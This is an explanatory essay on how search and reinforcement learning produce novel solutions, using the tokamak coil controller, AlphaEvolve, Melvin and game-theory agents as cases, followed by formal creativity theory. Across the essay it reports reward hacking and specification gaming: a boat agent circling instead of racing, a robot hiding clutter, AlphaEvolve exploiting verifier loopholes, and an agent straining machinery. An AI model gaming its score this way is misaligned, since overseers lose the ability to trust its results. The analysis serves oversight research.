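# How novel solutions from search and reinforcement learning challenge human oversight

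## How search and reinforcement learning reach solutions nobody specified

Reinforcement learning and search are two families of artificial intelligence methods for finding ways to do a task. People supply a way of scoring attempts, and a program makes many attempts and builds on the ones that score well. Because people don't specify how to do the task, the program may find a solution that no person had thought of, which is partly why engineers and scientists use these methods. It also finds solutions that score well but that nobody wants when the scoring leaves out something that matters.

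An *agent* is a program that chooses actions to score well on a task. The *overseer* is the person or team that sets the task, judges the solutions and decides whether anyone may use them. An example from fusion research shows why novel solutions are awkward for the overseer.

### The tokamak coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a hot and electrically charged gas, with the aim of producing energy from nuclear fusion. The plasma drifts and changes shape, so a control system must keep adjusting the coils that produce the fields. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes how the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained an agent to do this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

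In the conventional method, described in *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tracey, 2023), engineers choose which combinations of coils control each quantity, such as the plasma's current or its height in the vessel. They compute coil currents in advance, then design and tune a separate feedback loop for each quantity. The agent replaced all of this with one neural network that commands all 19 coils ten thousand times a second.

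*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, quotes an interview with Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers. He said the first successful agent held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. It used coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the controller had found a new control strategy, but they asked the DeepMind team not to use it again because they feared that something would eventually break. The team removed the agent's access to those coils and retrained it, and the resulting controller worked without the strain.

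Riedmiller said a human engineer would never have used the coils that way, knowing what it would do to the machine. In the conventional method, engineers apply that knowledge at the start, when they decide which coils control what. Nobody needs to write down "do not strain the structure", because nobody would build a feedback loop that strained it. Handing every coil to a single network removed that step, along with the knowledge engineers applied in it.

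The story of the strain rests on one participant's recollection, and Degrave and colleagues do not mention it. They report that their controllers used two kinds of coil together to drive the current through the plasma, whereas existing designs usually keep the two strictly separate. Riedmiller did not name the coils he meant, so this may or may not be the same behaviour. Learned control has since been used on a second machine, the DIII-D tokamak, where the controllers in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reached their targets from the first discharge.

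### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Tokamak control is also a good worked example of reinforcement learning, with figures from *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023). The *environment* is everything the agent acts on, and its *state* here is the condition of the plasma, the currents and the magnetic field at a given moment. The agent receives a partial view of that state through 92 sensor readings, along with the targets for the experiment. Its *policy*, the rule for choosing actions, turns these inputs into an *action*, here a set of 19 voltages. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step, and the cycle repeats. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and a second of plasma takes 10,000 steps.

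The aim is to find the policy π* with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Degrave and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so at ten thousand steps a second, a reward fifty milliseconds ahead carries less than one per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Such a sum leaves out slow damage to a machine over months of experiments unless somebody adds a term for it.

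The agent finds its policy by trial and error. During training the policy includes some randomness, so it tries different voltages in similar situations. The learning algorithm records the results, estimates which actions led to higher total reward and shifts the policy towards them. Training on the real tokamak would have been impractical, so Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of a simulator in parallel, usually for one to three days. They then loaded the finished policy onto TCV without further tuning.

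The designers exerted most of their influence through the reward. They measured the gap between each quantity and its target, converted it into a quality score between 0 and 1, and combined the scores into one number. A run that crossed certain limits, such as one on coil current, ended early with a large penalty.

### Three kinds of search

Search generates many candidate solutions, scores them and builds on the best. Its oldest use in AI is board games. In game-tree search, the program considers its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on down a branching tree. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the scores back up, assuming that each side picks its best option. It then plays the move with the best result. The full tree for the game of Go is far too big to examine, so DeepMind's AlphaGo used trained neural networks to pick out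 promising branches and score positions. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match now famous for AlphaGo's unconventional move 37.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of the better ones, discards the low scorers and repeats this over many generations. It doesn't require an opponent or a search tree, and the candidates can be almost anything a computer can copy, alter and score, from the shape of an antenna to the gait of a simulated robot.

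Program search guided by a language model follows the same process, but the changes come from a more knowledgeable source. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve using the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without forming a closed loop of three or four links. A simple local search would start from a random network, add or remove one link at a time, and keep the changes that raise the score. AlphaEvolve varies computer programs instead. A language model receives some of the better programs so far and writes modified versions. An evaluator, an ordinary piece of code, runs each version and scores the result, and the best versions are used in the next round.

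In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is a search procedure with a fixed time (say 100 seconds) to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials. The model's weights don't change, and *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that the system needs no training on the target problem. Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and beat it in several.

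### Why the results can depart from human practice

Search and reinforcement learning keep whatever scores well, whether or not anyone has done it before, so a departure from human practice counts as an error only if it lowers the score. Supervised learning, by contrast, needs labelled data, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes. When the labels are human decisions, the program is trained to reproduce them, and any departure counts as an error.

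These methods still use human knowledge. Physicists built the tokamak simulator, and AlphaEvolve's language model learned from code that people wrote. But selection keeps a conventional candidate only until another scores higher. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, described the program as stacking "micro discoveries" on top of each other, millions of times over. Each may be a small change from the one before, but the final result can still be far from anything people do.

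Search and reinforcement learning are not guaranteed to find new solutions. AlphaEvolve mostly rediscovered results mathematicians already had, and Georgiev and colleagues think that experts using traditional methods could likely have matched some of its improvements. They also found that it sometimes performs poorly when the score does not rise smoothly towards a good solution. The defensible claim is only that these methods allow departures from human practice and reward those that score well.

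Designers often leave the solution unspecified on purpose. Degrave and colleagues write that a well-designed reward function "will be minimally specified", to give the algorithm as much room as possible. When they specified only the plasma's position and current, the agent produced, without being told to, a less elongated plasma, which eliminates the vertical instability. The surprise was welcome, but a similarly loose specification let another agent strain the machine.

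### What a task leaves out

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". The environment determines which actions are possible and what follows from them. Together, the reward signal and the environment fully define the task. People write both, and both omit things that the designers take for granted.

Felici (2022), in *Control of tokamak plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists eighteen components from which the team could build the reward, including the plasma's position and shape, the current difference between two of the coils, and a penalty for exceeding voltage limits. None of them measures mechanical force. Yet the simulator code that Felici describes has a module for monitoring limits on coil forces, so the physicists plainly knew about these forces and could probably compute them.

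The simulated environment had gaps too. TCV's real power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction, and the simplified model of them did not reproduce this. The team knew about this omission, unlike the one that led to the strain, so they marked currents near zero as undesirable, and the policy learned to raise the voltage at the moment of reversal. Dharna and colleagues say the worst safety failures lie in "the foundational assumptions we forget to codify", and a designer is unlikely to find a forgotten assumption by rereading the reward.

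*Reward hacking*, or specification gaming, occurs when an agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Dharna and colleagues imagine a household robot that is rewarded for leaving little clutter visible, so it hides things in the wrong cupboards and under tables. Georgiev and colleagues report similar behavior in search, where AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the *verifier*, the automatic check that accepts or rejects a solution.

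The tokamak controller does not fit this definition well. It did hold the plasma, whereas a controller that behaved like the household robot would only have appeared to, but it breached a limit on how to hold it. The case counts as reward hacking if "the purpose of the task" is stretched to include keeping the machine intact, but that reading obscures the fact that the control strategy was both a real discovery and unacceptable in use. The score could not have shown that the strategy was unacceptable, because it did not include the limit.

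### The overseer's three jobs

An overseer can intervene before training by anticipating what the agent may find and ruling out bad solutions. Tracey and colleagues partly did this when they cut long episodes into shorter pieces to speed up learning. They saw that the coil currents would reset at the start of each piece, so an agent might learn to drive the coils too hard without consequences. That problem never appeared, but nobody had predicted the strain on TCV that did. Experience with earlier agents is a limited guide to what a new one will find, because a stronger search can reach flaws in a task that weaker methods never reached. Dharna and colleagues warn of this after a case from the video game NetHack.

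People who have to judge a solution can sometimes do so without understanding the system that found it. The physicists in Lausanne knew their machine and could see which coils were active, so they did not need to understand the learned controller's policy. Felici describes the controller as a "black-box agent", whereas the link between a conventional controller's settings and its performance is usually clear. Similarly, mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve often cannot easily interpret the search programs it evolves, but they can study the finished mathematical object.

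If the judgement is unfavourable, the overseer must correct the task or the agent. The DeepMind team removed some coils from the agent's set of actions, which also ruled out any gentle use of those coils that might have been useful. A penalty for strain would have kept such uses open, but it would have added another term to weigh against all the others. The effects of changing a reward are hard to predict, and Tracey and colleagues concede that reward design "is an art". When they demanded more precision in a simple task, holding a plasma in its starting shape, the average shape error in simulation fell from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres. In a harder task, they applied a similarly strict standard to the position of two points in the magnetic field from the start of training. The average error in those positions rose from 0.67 to 1.20 centimetres, with wide variation between runs, because the agent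 seldom came close enough to the target to receive any useful signal. Training on the lenient reward first and tightening it afterwards cut the original error by 57 per cent.

One episode cannot settle how far an overseer can rely on any of these jobs. It is unclear what "new" should mean for a solution, since the physicists' surprise, the strategy's usefulness and its danger were separate facts. It is also unclear how anyone would measure a solution's distance from what engineers already knew. Two broader claims need testing too: that solutions from outside a familiar way of thinking are harder to judge, and that overseers cannot anticipate what a capable agent will find. The tokamak case seems to count against the first, because the physicists recognised the trouble once they saw it, and for the second, because nobody had predicted it. If foresight fails more generally, overseers will have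 to rely on judgement and correction, and it matters a good deal how much discovery they would give up in doing so.

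## New, surprising, valuable, unintended: four properties that come apart

The controller that strained the tokamak was new, surprising, valuable, and unintended. It did something no engineer had done before, surprised the physicists in Lausanne, held the plasma, and broke an unwritten rule. Everyday words such as "creative" and "unexpected" do not distinguish between these properties, although a solution can have any one of them without the others.

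A solution is *novel* if it differs from a stated reference set of earlier solutions. Novelty alone is easy to achieve. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) describes a program called Melvin, which designs optics experiments by placing components on a virtual table. With 120 choices for each component, an experiment of 15 components has 120¹⁵ possible configurations, or about 10³¹. A configuration picked at random is almost certainly one that nobody has built, but it will usually do nothing interesting or surprising.

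A result is *surprising* when it differs from what a particular observer expected. If a chess program that beats every grandmaster falls into a trap from a beginners' book, its owner will be surprised, but the move is old, bad and legal.

*Value* is how well a solution serves the overseer's purpose. A learned controller that held the plasma exactly as existing controllers do would be valuable but not new, surprising or unintended. The purpose has to be stated because, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden points out in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), "valuable" can mean interesting, useful, beautiful or simple.

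A solution is *unintended* if it scores well in a way that the people who set the task did not mean to allow, whether or not they wrote the restriction down. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which researchers used the game's points as the reward. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and outscored human players by 20 per cent on average without finishing the race. This surprised the researchers. If another agent trained on the same points also learned to circle, its behaviour would be neither new nor surprising, but it would still be unintended and useless as racing.

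In these terms, reward hacking produces a solution that is unintended and lacks value, whereas the tokamak controller was unintended but partly valuable.

### Definitions of creativity

Psychologists mostly define creativity as requiring both originality and effectiveness, a definition that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger traced and restated in 2012. *Intelligence and Creativity* objects that this captures only creative achievement, when an observer recognises the result, and misses the process that led to it. The objection matters less to an overseer, who mostly deals with results. A more practical difficulty is that the definition has proved hard to turn into a score, as Kim and Runco concede in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*.

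Boden's best-known definition of creativity, quoted in *Creativity and Machine Learning* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2021), is the ability to generate ideas or artifacts that are "new, surprising and valuable". In her 2009 article, she requires only novelty and value. One reason for keeping surprise, given in *searching for surprise*, is that novelty does not account for when a discovery is made. AlphaGo's move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, at a time when Go teachers allowed that move only on the third or fourth. It is still new relative to the games played before 2016, but it no longer surprises strong players, who now treat it as reasonable.

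The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, makes a more formal case for three parts. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability *p* that the person would produce it straight away, its eventual usefulness *u*, and the person's prior knowledge *v* of that usefulness. Its creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where 1 − p is originality and 1 − v is surprise. An idea with p = 0.2, u = 0.8 and v = 0.5 scores 0.32. Because the terms multiply, a perpetual-motion machine scores zero however ingenious it is, since it can't work. If *v* is left out, a lucky guess looks the same as expertise: in both cases the person produces a useful answer at once, and only prior knowledge separates them.

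That argument for a third term is convincing, but the formula has to be applied carefully when the solver is a program. Simonton defines all three numbers for one person, who both has the idea and finds out whether it works. When the solver is an agent, *p* describes the agent's policy, but the surprise that matters to oversight is the overseer's. Simonton's "surprise" is also closer to ignorance than to a violated expectation, since a person can know nothing about an idea's usefulness without having predicted anything.

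None of these definitions considers whether a solution was intended. This matters less to people who study human inventors, because an inventor often chooses the purpose as well as the solution. An agent works on a task that somebody else has set, so its solution can always diverge from that person's purpose. The strained-coil strategy would score well on originality, surprise and some measures of usefulness, but the formula doesn't account for the fact that the physicists wanted it stopped.

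### New to whom

Boden distinguishes two meanings of "new". An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to the person who had it, no matter how many others had it before. It is also historically novel if nobody else had it before. She argues that a theory of creativity has to explain psychological novelty, since that covers the historical kind too.

Research on how agents cope with changes in their surroundings has a similar split. In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) note that some researchers define novelty relative to one agent's experience and others relative to the environment's history. They argue that if novelty depends on experience, two agents can be compared on the same novelty only if they have identical pasts. Similarly, a claim that an agent found a new solution means little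 until someone specifies what the solution is new relative to.

When a person calls something "new to me", they are comparing it with both what they have done and what they have read. An agent has separate records of these, and it helps to distinguish four reference sets when judging whether something is new to it.

Novelty relative to the agent's *own past behaviour* is the easiest kind to check, because engineers can log everything the agent does. But an agent can easily do something new by this standard without achieving anything. In an experiment by Whidden (2024) that Dharna and colleagues describe, an agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for reaching screens unlike any it had stored. It left the first room but then got stuck in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new images.

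AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned by playing against itself. During 40 days of training it found the standard corner sequences that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for sequences of its own, which top players now study. Its *training data*, the examples it learned from, included no human games, so even the standard sequences were new to the program.

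The *human record* is what people have already done or published. A solution missing from this record is also missing from any training data drawn wholly from it, but a solution missing from the training data may still be in the record. Absence from the record is therefore the stricter test of novelty. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, a program search guided by a language model, met it by producing the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid one can choose with no three in a line. It can be hard to decide what counts as part of the record. The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017 with bets many times the size of the pot. Weak players had always made such bets for no good reason, and experts avoided them partly because of that association. The bets were therefore already in the record, though experts had lacked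 a sound way of using them.

The *overseer's expectations* are the solutions the overseer would have predicted, rather than a set of earlier solutions. A solution that departs from them is surprising. They belong on the list because people often call something new when they mean they didn't expect it.

### Ten dimensions from two crystals

Melvin produced a result that tests these definitions. Its developer, the physicist Mario Krenn, wanted experiments that would create complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles that correlates their measurement results. The *dimension* of the entanglement is the number of matching alternatives the particles share. In Krenn's simplified picture, two photons entangled in three dimensions are both red, both green or both blue.

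Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to emit one such pair. Each pair had three alternatives, which made 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, and he told Dharna and colleagues that he took this to be the absolute upper limit. After roughly 50,000 hours of processor time, the program had found states with 21 different entanglement structures. Twenty had no more than nine dimensions, and one had ten.

It took several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to find out why. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. In the program's set-up, either one crystal emitted all the photons or the other did, with both possibilities in superposition, and this gave the photons a further way to be entangled that his sum had not counted. The underlying technique came from an experiment that Zou, Wang and Mandel reported in 1991. Two crystals can each emit a pair, one into paths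 a and b, the other into c and d, which gives the state

(|a⟩|b⟩ + |c⟩|d⟩) / √2

If the experimenter lines up b and d so that they become a single path, the state turns into

(|a⟩ + |c⟩)|d⟩ / √2

The photon in path d no longer carries any information about which crystal it came from, and its partner is in a superposition of paths a and c.

Whether the solution was new depends on what it is compared with. The technique was new to Krenn. It was also absent from the toolbox of components Melvin started with, and from the useful combinations the program adds to that toolbox as it runs, a feature described in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015). But it had been in the human record for more than twenty years. According to *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016), nobody had investigated it as a way to generate entanglement. The paper qualifies this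 claim by noting that a widely used source of entangled photon pairs is the simplest special case of the technique, so physicists were already using one instance of it without recognising the general method.

Even with a fixed reference set, whether a solution counts as new can depend on how one describes it. The optical trick was old, but the general method of using it to entangle many photons was new. Anyone measuring novelty therefore has to choose a level of description.

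The ten-dimensional state was surprising, but it is hard to call it unintended, since Krenn was hoping for complex entanglement. Krenn had predicted a maximum of nine dimensions and calls this "the limit that I imposed", although the program contained no such limit. Krenn and colleagues describe the arrangement that made the ten-dimensional state possible as "allowed but not enforced". The tokamak surprise came about in much the same way, because the physicists also had a limit in mind that nobody had built into the task. But they wanted their limit kept, whereas Krenn was mistaken about what two crystals could do.

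The search did not score most of what made Krenn's result valuable. Melvin's output included the ten-dimensional state alongside twenty others. The physicists worked out why the set-up behaved as it did, generalised the technique by hand, and found a link between quantum experiments and graph theory that has since led to laboratory tests by several groups. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the paper's co-authors had invented its theoretical idea. That seems fair about the starting point but too modest about the generalisation.

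### Rediscovered strategies

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Agents trained independently on this game defected continuously. Foerster and colleagues (2018) then built LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each agent accounts for how its actions will change the other's policy. Dharna and colleagues recount that the LOLA agents surprised the researchers by learning tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and defects only in response to a defection.

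Agents trained with Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (Lu and colleagues, 2022), which uses no explicit model of the opponent, found a form of extortion. This is a strategy that lets the opponent raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's more. Game theorists had identified such strategies about ten years earlier.

Both strategies were new to the agents, but people already knew them. Krenn was surprised by the solution itself, but tit-for-tat was famous, so the researchers must have been surprised that these agents found it. Dharna and colleagues remark that with slightly different dates, the M-FOS result would have counted as a discovery by a machine. The agents would have been the same, so historical novelty is a poor guide to what an agent can do. Rediscovering a strategy without access to the original is good evidence of capability. Playing tit-for-tat would not be such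 evidence for an agent built on a language model, since its training data would almost certainly include descriptions of the strategy.

Extortion also shows that a solution's value depends on whose goals we judge it by. It earns the agent that uses it a high reward at the other player's expense. This is an interesting finding in a study of repeated games, but a company whose agent negotiated with customers might well consider the same policy unintended.

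| Case | Own past behaviour | Training data | Human record | Overseer's expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero: standard corner sequences | New | No human examples | Known for centuries | Not recorded |
| FunSearch: cap sets | New | New | New | Exceeded |
| Pokémon agent: watching flowers | New images | No human examples | Nothing new | Violated |
| Tokamak: strained coils | Not recorded | No human examples | New | Violated |
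| Melvin: ten dimensions | New | Absent from its toolbox | Old technique, new use | Violated |
| LOLA: tit-for-tat | New | No human examples | Known by 1981 | Violated |
| M-FOS: extortion | New | No human examples | Known for about a decade | Violated |

The last column looks more uniform than it should because all these accounts come from a collection of surprises. People were surprised by old solutions as well as new ones, but we can't tell from these accounts how often agents find something new that everybody expected.

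### Novelty and surprise as violated expectations

In *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, computational creativity researchers Kazjon Grace and Mary Lou Maher propose unexpectedness as a common basis for several of these ideas. They define it as the degree to which something violates an observer's confident predictions. Novelty is a violation of the prediction that a field will continue as it has in the past. Surprise is the observer's emotional response to unexpectedness. Transformation, a change in the rules of what a field considers possible, corresponds to surprise measured by how much the new thing changes the observer's knowledge.

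The word "confident" matters here because it separates unexpectedness from ignorance. Somebody who knows nothing about tokamaks has no firm predictions about coils, so no strategy for using them could be unexpected in this sense. Grace and Maher add a measure of confidence to their model specifically to make this distinction, which fixes the weakness in Simonton's version of surprise. The measure also suits oversight, where problems often start with an assumption that somebody was sure of.

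The scheme is less good at keeping novelty separate. A random arrangement of optical parts differs from everything ever built, but it barely registers because it violates no confident prediction. Grace and Maher might welcome this, since they report the complaint that distance-based measures give too much credit to noise. It is a loss for an overseer, though, because a behaviour that nobody has tried before may need testing even if nobody had any expectation about it.

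Grace and Maher's scheme covers three kinds of difference but, as they acknowledge, not value. They write that something solely novel is "merely weird" and something solely valuable is "merely good"; any of the three kinds of difference can indicate creativity, but only together with value. The scheme also leaves out whether a result was intended. An overseer can correctly predict an exploit and still not want it, because expecting something to happen is different from thinking it should be allowed.

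### Which property matters for which job

When a result surprises an overseer, the overseer has failed to anticipate what the agent would find. Whether the result is new to the human record matters only indirectly, because the overseer could have looked up a published solution. Krenn might have expected more than nine dimensions if he had known about the 1991 experiment. The LOLA researchers already knew the relevant prior work, but they needed a better idea of which strategies their agents could reach, and more reading about tit-for-tat would not have given them that.

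Judging a solution means assessing its value for a stated use. Surprise can help an overseer decide what to examine, but it is weak evidence of that value. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention biases evaluations* argues that because surprise is subjective, people can rate the same idea differently depending on their experience when they encounter it. Novelty matters because a solution outside the human record has no history of use. Novelty relative to the agent's own past also matters, because an overseer's approval of last month's behaviour does not extend to a policy that now behaves differently.

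Whether a solution needs correcting depends on whether it was unintended. Knowing about the lagoon in CoastRunners doesn't stop an agent from circling in it, so someone still has to change the points or the course. When Melvin's result surprised Krenn, he needed to correct his arithmetic, not the program. If he had coded his limit of nine as a check on the results, Melvin would have discarded the one that led to a new method.

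## Exploring a space of solutions and changing it

Krenn's limit of nine dimensions came from his way of thinking about the two crystals. Boden uses the term *conceptual space* for the set of solutions that a way of thinking allows. The ten-dimensional state lay outside Krenn's conceptual space, so he was unlikely to find it by working harder with the same approach. The difference between searching such a space and changing it is central to Boden's account of creativity.

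Boden distinguishes three forms of creativity and thinks AI can model all of them. In *combinational* creativity, a person combines features of existing ideas, as when an engineer fits a boat's hull to an aeroplane. In *exploratory* creativity, the person searches a conceptual space for something new and valuable without changing its rules. A new solution inside an existing space therefore has *exploratory novelty*. In *transformational* creativity, the person changes the rules, and a solution that becomes possible only through such a change has *transformational novelty*.

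Boden's usual example of transformation is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring. Chemists had thought of carbon atoms as joining up in chains, and nobody could have found the ring by trying more chains. *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (Wiggins, 2006) points out that the standard for judging the idea did not change. Chemists still asked whether a theory explained the data, and the ring explained it better than chains did.

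Boden's essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), allows for changes to a way of thinking that range from a gentle tweak to one so decisive that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Most are less decisive than that. In *Search and notions of creativity*, Johnson imagines a program that searches for melodies. Its designer first defines a melody as a sequence of notes in one key, then thinks of melodies that change key halfway through and widens the definition to include them. The designer could go on widening it indefinitely.

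The size of a space is a poor guide to how much room it leaves for invention. Johnson notes that finding the maximum of a function over all the whole numbers means searching an infinite space, yet it hardly seems creative. Composers still find new melodies, even though there are only finitely many of any fixed length.

### The formal version

Boden's critics complained that she never made clear how the parts of her theory fit together. Wiggins restated it in terms of sets and functions, and Ritchie, in *A closer look at creativity as search*, tidied up the mathematics. In Ritchie's notation, a system that explores has four parts:

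- **P**, the possible solutions of some kind, such as all sequences of words.
- **N**, the acceptability function, which gives each solution a number from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the norms of its kind.
- **V**, the evaluation function, which gives each solution a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is.
- **Q**, the traversal strategy, which takes the list of solutions found so far and produces the next list.

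Ritchie illustrates these with McGonagall, a program that writes poetry. Its grammar serves as N, because a text has to be well formed to count as a candidate. Its scores for rhythm and closeness to an intended message serve as V. Q is a genetic algorithm, a form of evolutionary search.

The conceptual space C contains every solution that N rates above a threshold α:

C = {c in P : N(c) > α}

Ritchie sets α at 0.5 for this purpose. A bad poem is still recognisably a poem, so N can be high where V is low. Boden separated the two less cleanly. Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger (2024), in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes*, point out that she defined a conceptual space as a way of thinking "familiar to (and valued by)" a social group, as though everything inside it were valuable. Separating N from V allows for good solutions that nobody would recognise as normal, which are the ones that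 cause trouble for an overseer.

Wiggins also separates the space from the way someone searches it. An expert organist can harmonise a tune in the style of Bach at first sight, while a beginner struggles. Both follow the same rules of harmony (N), but the organist has a much better way of searching (Q). A particular searcher may therefore be unable to reach a solution that lies inside the space. Combinational creativity needs no separate mechanism, because Q works on a whole list of earlier solutions and can combine any of them.

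Transformation is then a search at a higher level, the *meta-level*, where each candidate is a triple (N, V, Q) describing a different system for exploring P, rather than a single poem or controller. The meta-level has its own acceptability and evaluation functions to rate these triples, and its own traversal strategy to move between them. Ritchie counts a move to a new triple as a transformation if N has changed, even if it rates only one solution differently. He suggests that people who think of transformation as radical may want a stricter definition.

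Wiggins recognises a change to Q as a second kind of transformation. The beginner who becomes an expert organist can find harmonies that were previously out of reach, but the rules of Bach's style do not change. Wiggins regards this as different in scale from a change to N, which alters what a whole community takes the rules to be. He considers either kind valuable if it makes reachable at least one new solution that the original V rates highly, as the benzene ring did.

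Wiggins noticed that a search can also leave the conceptual space without anyone changing the rules, because the definitions don't force Q to stay inside C. He calls a solution that the search reaches outside C an *aberration*. He chose the unflattering word deliberately, because people are often hostile to work that breaks with an accepted style. Aberration is *perfect* if V rates all such solutions highly, *productive* if it rates only some of them highly, and *pointless* if it rates none of them highly.

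### Ten solutions

Suppose a task has ten possible solutions, numbered 1 to 10. N accepts 1 to 6, V rates 5 and 8 highly, and the search reaches 4, 5, 8 and 9. Then

C = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}

aberrations = {4, 5, 8, 9} minus C = {8, 9}

Solution 4 is normal and mediocre. Solution 5 is a good result of ordinary exploration. Solutions 8 and 9 are aberrations. Only 8 scores highly under V, so this is a case of productive aberration.

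Wiggins recommends that the community consider widening N to take in the new solutions when an aberration is perfect, and that the searcher change Q to stop producing them when it is pointless. A productive aberration calls for both changes, so here N would expand to accept 8, and Q would change to avoid 9. Under Ritchie's definition, this change to N is a transformation, even though it adds only one solution. Wiggins concedes that such a small change is hard to rank above a difficult discovery inside the old space, unless the added solution is very significant in itself.

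The example also shows that restricting a search to familiar solutions can exclude good ones. An overseer who confined this search to solutions 1 to 6 would still get 5 but would lose 8. If V rated only 8 highly, the overseer would get nothing good. Wiggins calls this condition *conceptual uninspiration*, and the only ways to fix it are to change N or V or to let the search stray.

Now suppose that V is an agent's reward. Solution 8 scores well and looks like nothing the overseer has seen before. It might be a discovery, such as a better way of controlling a plasma, or a reward hack like the household robot's hidden clutter. N, V and Q are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell a discovery from a reward hack from those three functions alone.

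Wiggins's remedy doesn't help with this. He proposes using the valued aberrations as positive examples from which a program could learn a wider N. If V is only the reward, this would add a reward hack to the space of accepted solutions as readily as a discovery.

The overseer needs a second evaluation, W, which rates each solution by what the designers wanted. The table sets out the two cases.

| Solution reached | Accepted by N | Rated highly by V | W if 8 is a discovery | W if 8 is a reward hack |
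|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | Low | Low |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| 8 | No | Yes | High | Low |
| 9 | No | No | Low | Low |

W fits naturally into Ritchie's version of the theory. He distinguishes an internal assessment, which uses the system's own N and V, from an external one, which uses independent measures such as human judgements. He made the distinction to profile creative programs, not to address reward hacking, but an overseer's judgement is an external measure in this sense.

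W can differ from the reward on any solution, including those inside the space. A student who has memorised leaked answers hands in an ordinary-looking exam script, and solution 5 could likewise be a reward hack that looks normal. An overseer who inspected only the aberrations would miss it. Solution 9 might be something the designers would have liked, in which case the reward is steering the agent away from it. W also takes a lot of work to evaluate, because it usually depends on people looking at the solution. If designers could compute it easily and reliably, they would train the agent on it and would not need a separate V.

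### The agent's space and the overseer's

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe their agents using a *Markov decision process* rather than N, V and Q. This model combines states, actions and rewards with the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Lahikainen and colleagues listed eleven ways to translate between this model and the Wiggins–Ritchie theory and worked out three of them, which differ in what they treat as a "solution".

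| Mapping | A solution is | The conceptual space contains | The space changes when | An aberration is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | One state | Every state in the process | Never | Impossible |
| Transition | One step: a state, an action and the next state | Steps with probability above α | A new policy moves a step across α | An improbable step |
| Trajectory | A whole sequence of steps | Sequences with probability above α | A new policy moves a sequence across α | An improbable sequence |

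For the transition mapping, the acceptability of a step is the probability that the agent chooses the action multiplied by the probability that the action leads to the next state:

N(s, a, s′) = π(a | s) × T(s′ | s, a)

A robot is at a fork in a corridor. Turning left always leads to one room and turning right to another, so T is 1 for both turns. At first the robot's policy is to go left 95 per cent of the time and right 5 per cent. If α is 0.1, the right turn has an acceptability of 0.05 and lies outside the space. When the robot does turn right, that is an aberration, and if it finds a reward there, the aberration is valued. Training then raises the probability of turning right to 80 per cent. The right turn is now inside the space, N has changed, and the robot has carried out a transformation.

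Under the state mapping, the same robot has not transformed the space in Boden's sense. Both rooms were among the states of the process from the beginning, and the agent cannot add states. Its new policy counts as a change to Q, the lesser kind of transformation. Lahikainen and colleagues regard the lack of Boden's kind of transformation as a fault in the state mapping, since she thought it the deepest form of creativity. They suggest defining the space by the agent's own model of the states, which the agent could revise.

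The trajectory mapping gives a different result again, because it multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. A run of ten steps, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 0.03 when judged from the start. With α at 0.1, the run is an aberration even though each step is normal. Lahikainen and colleagues leave the influence of α for later work, but on long tasks the choice of α could largely determine whether a run counts as an aberration.

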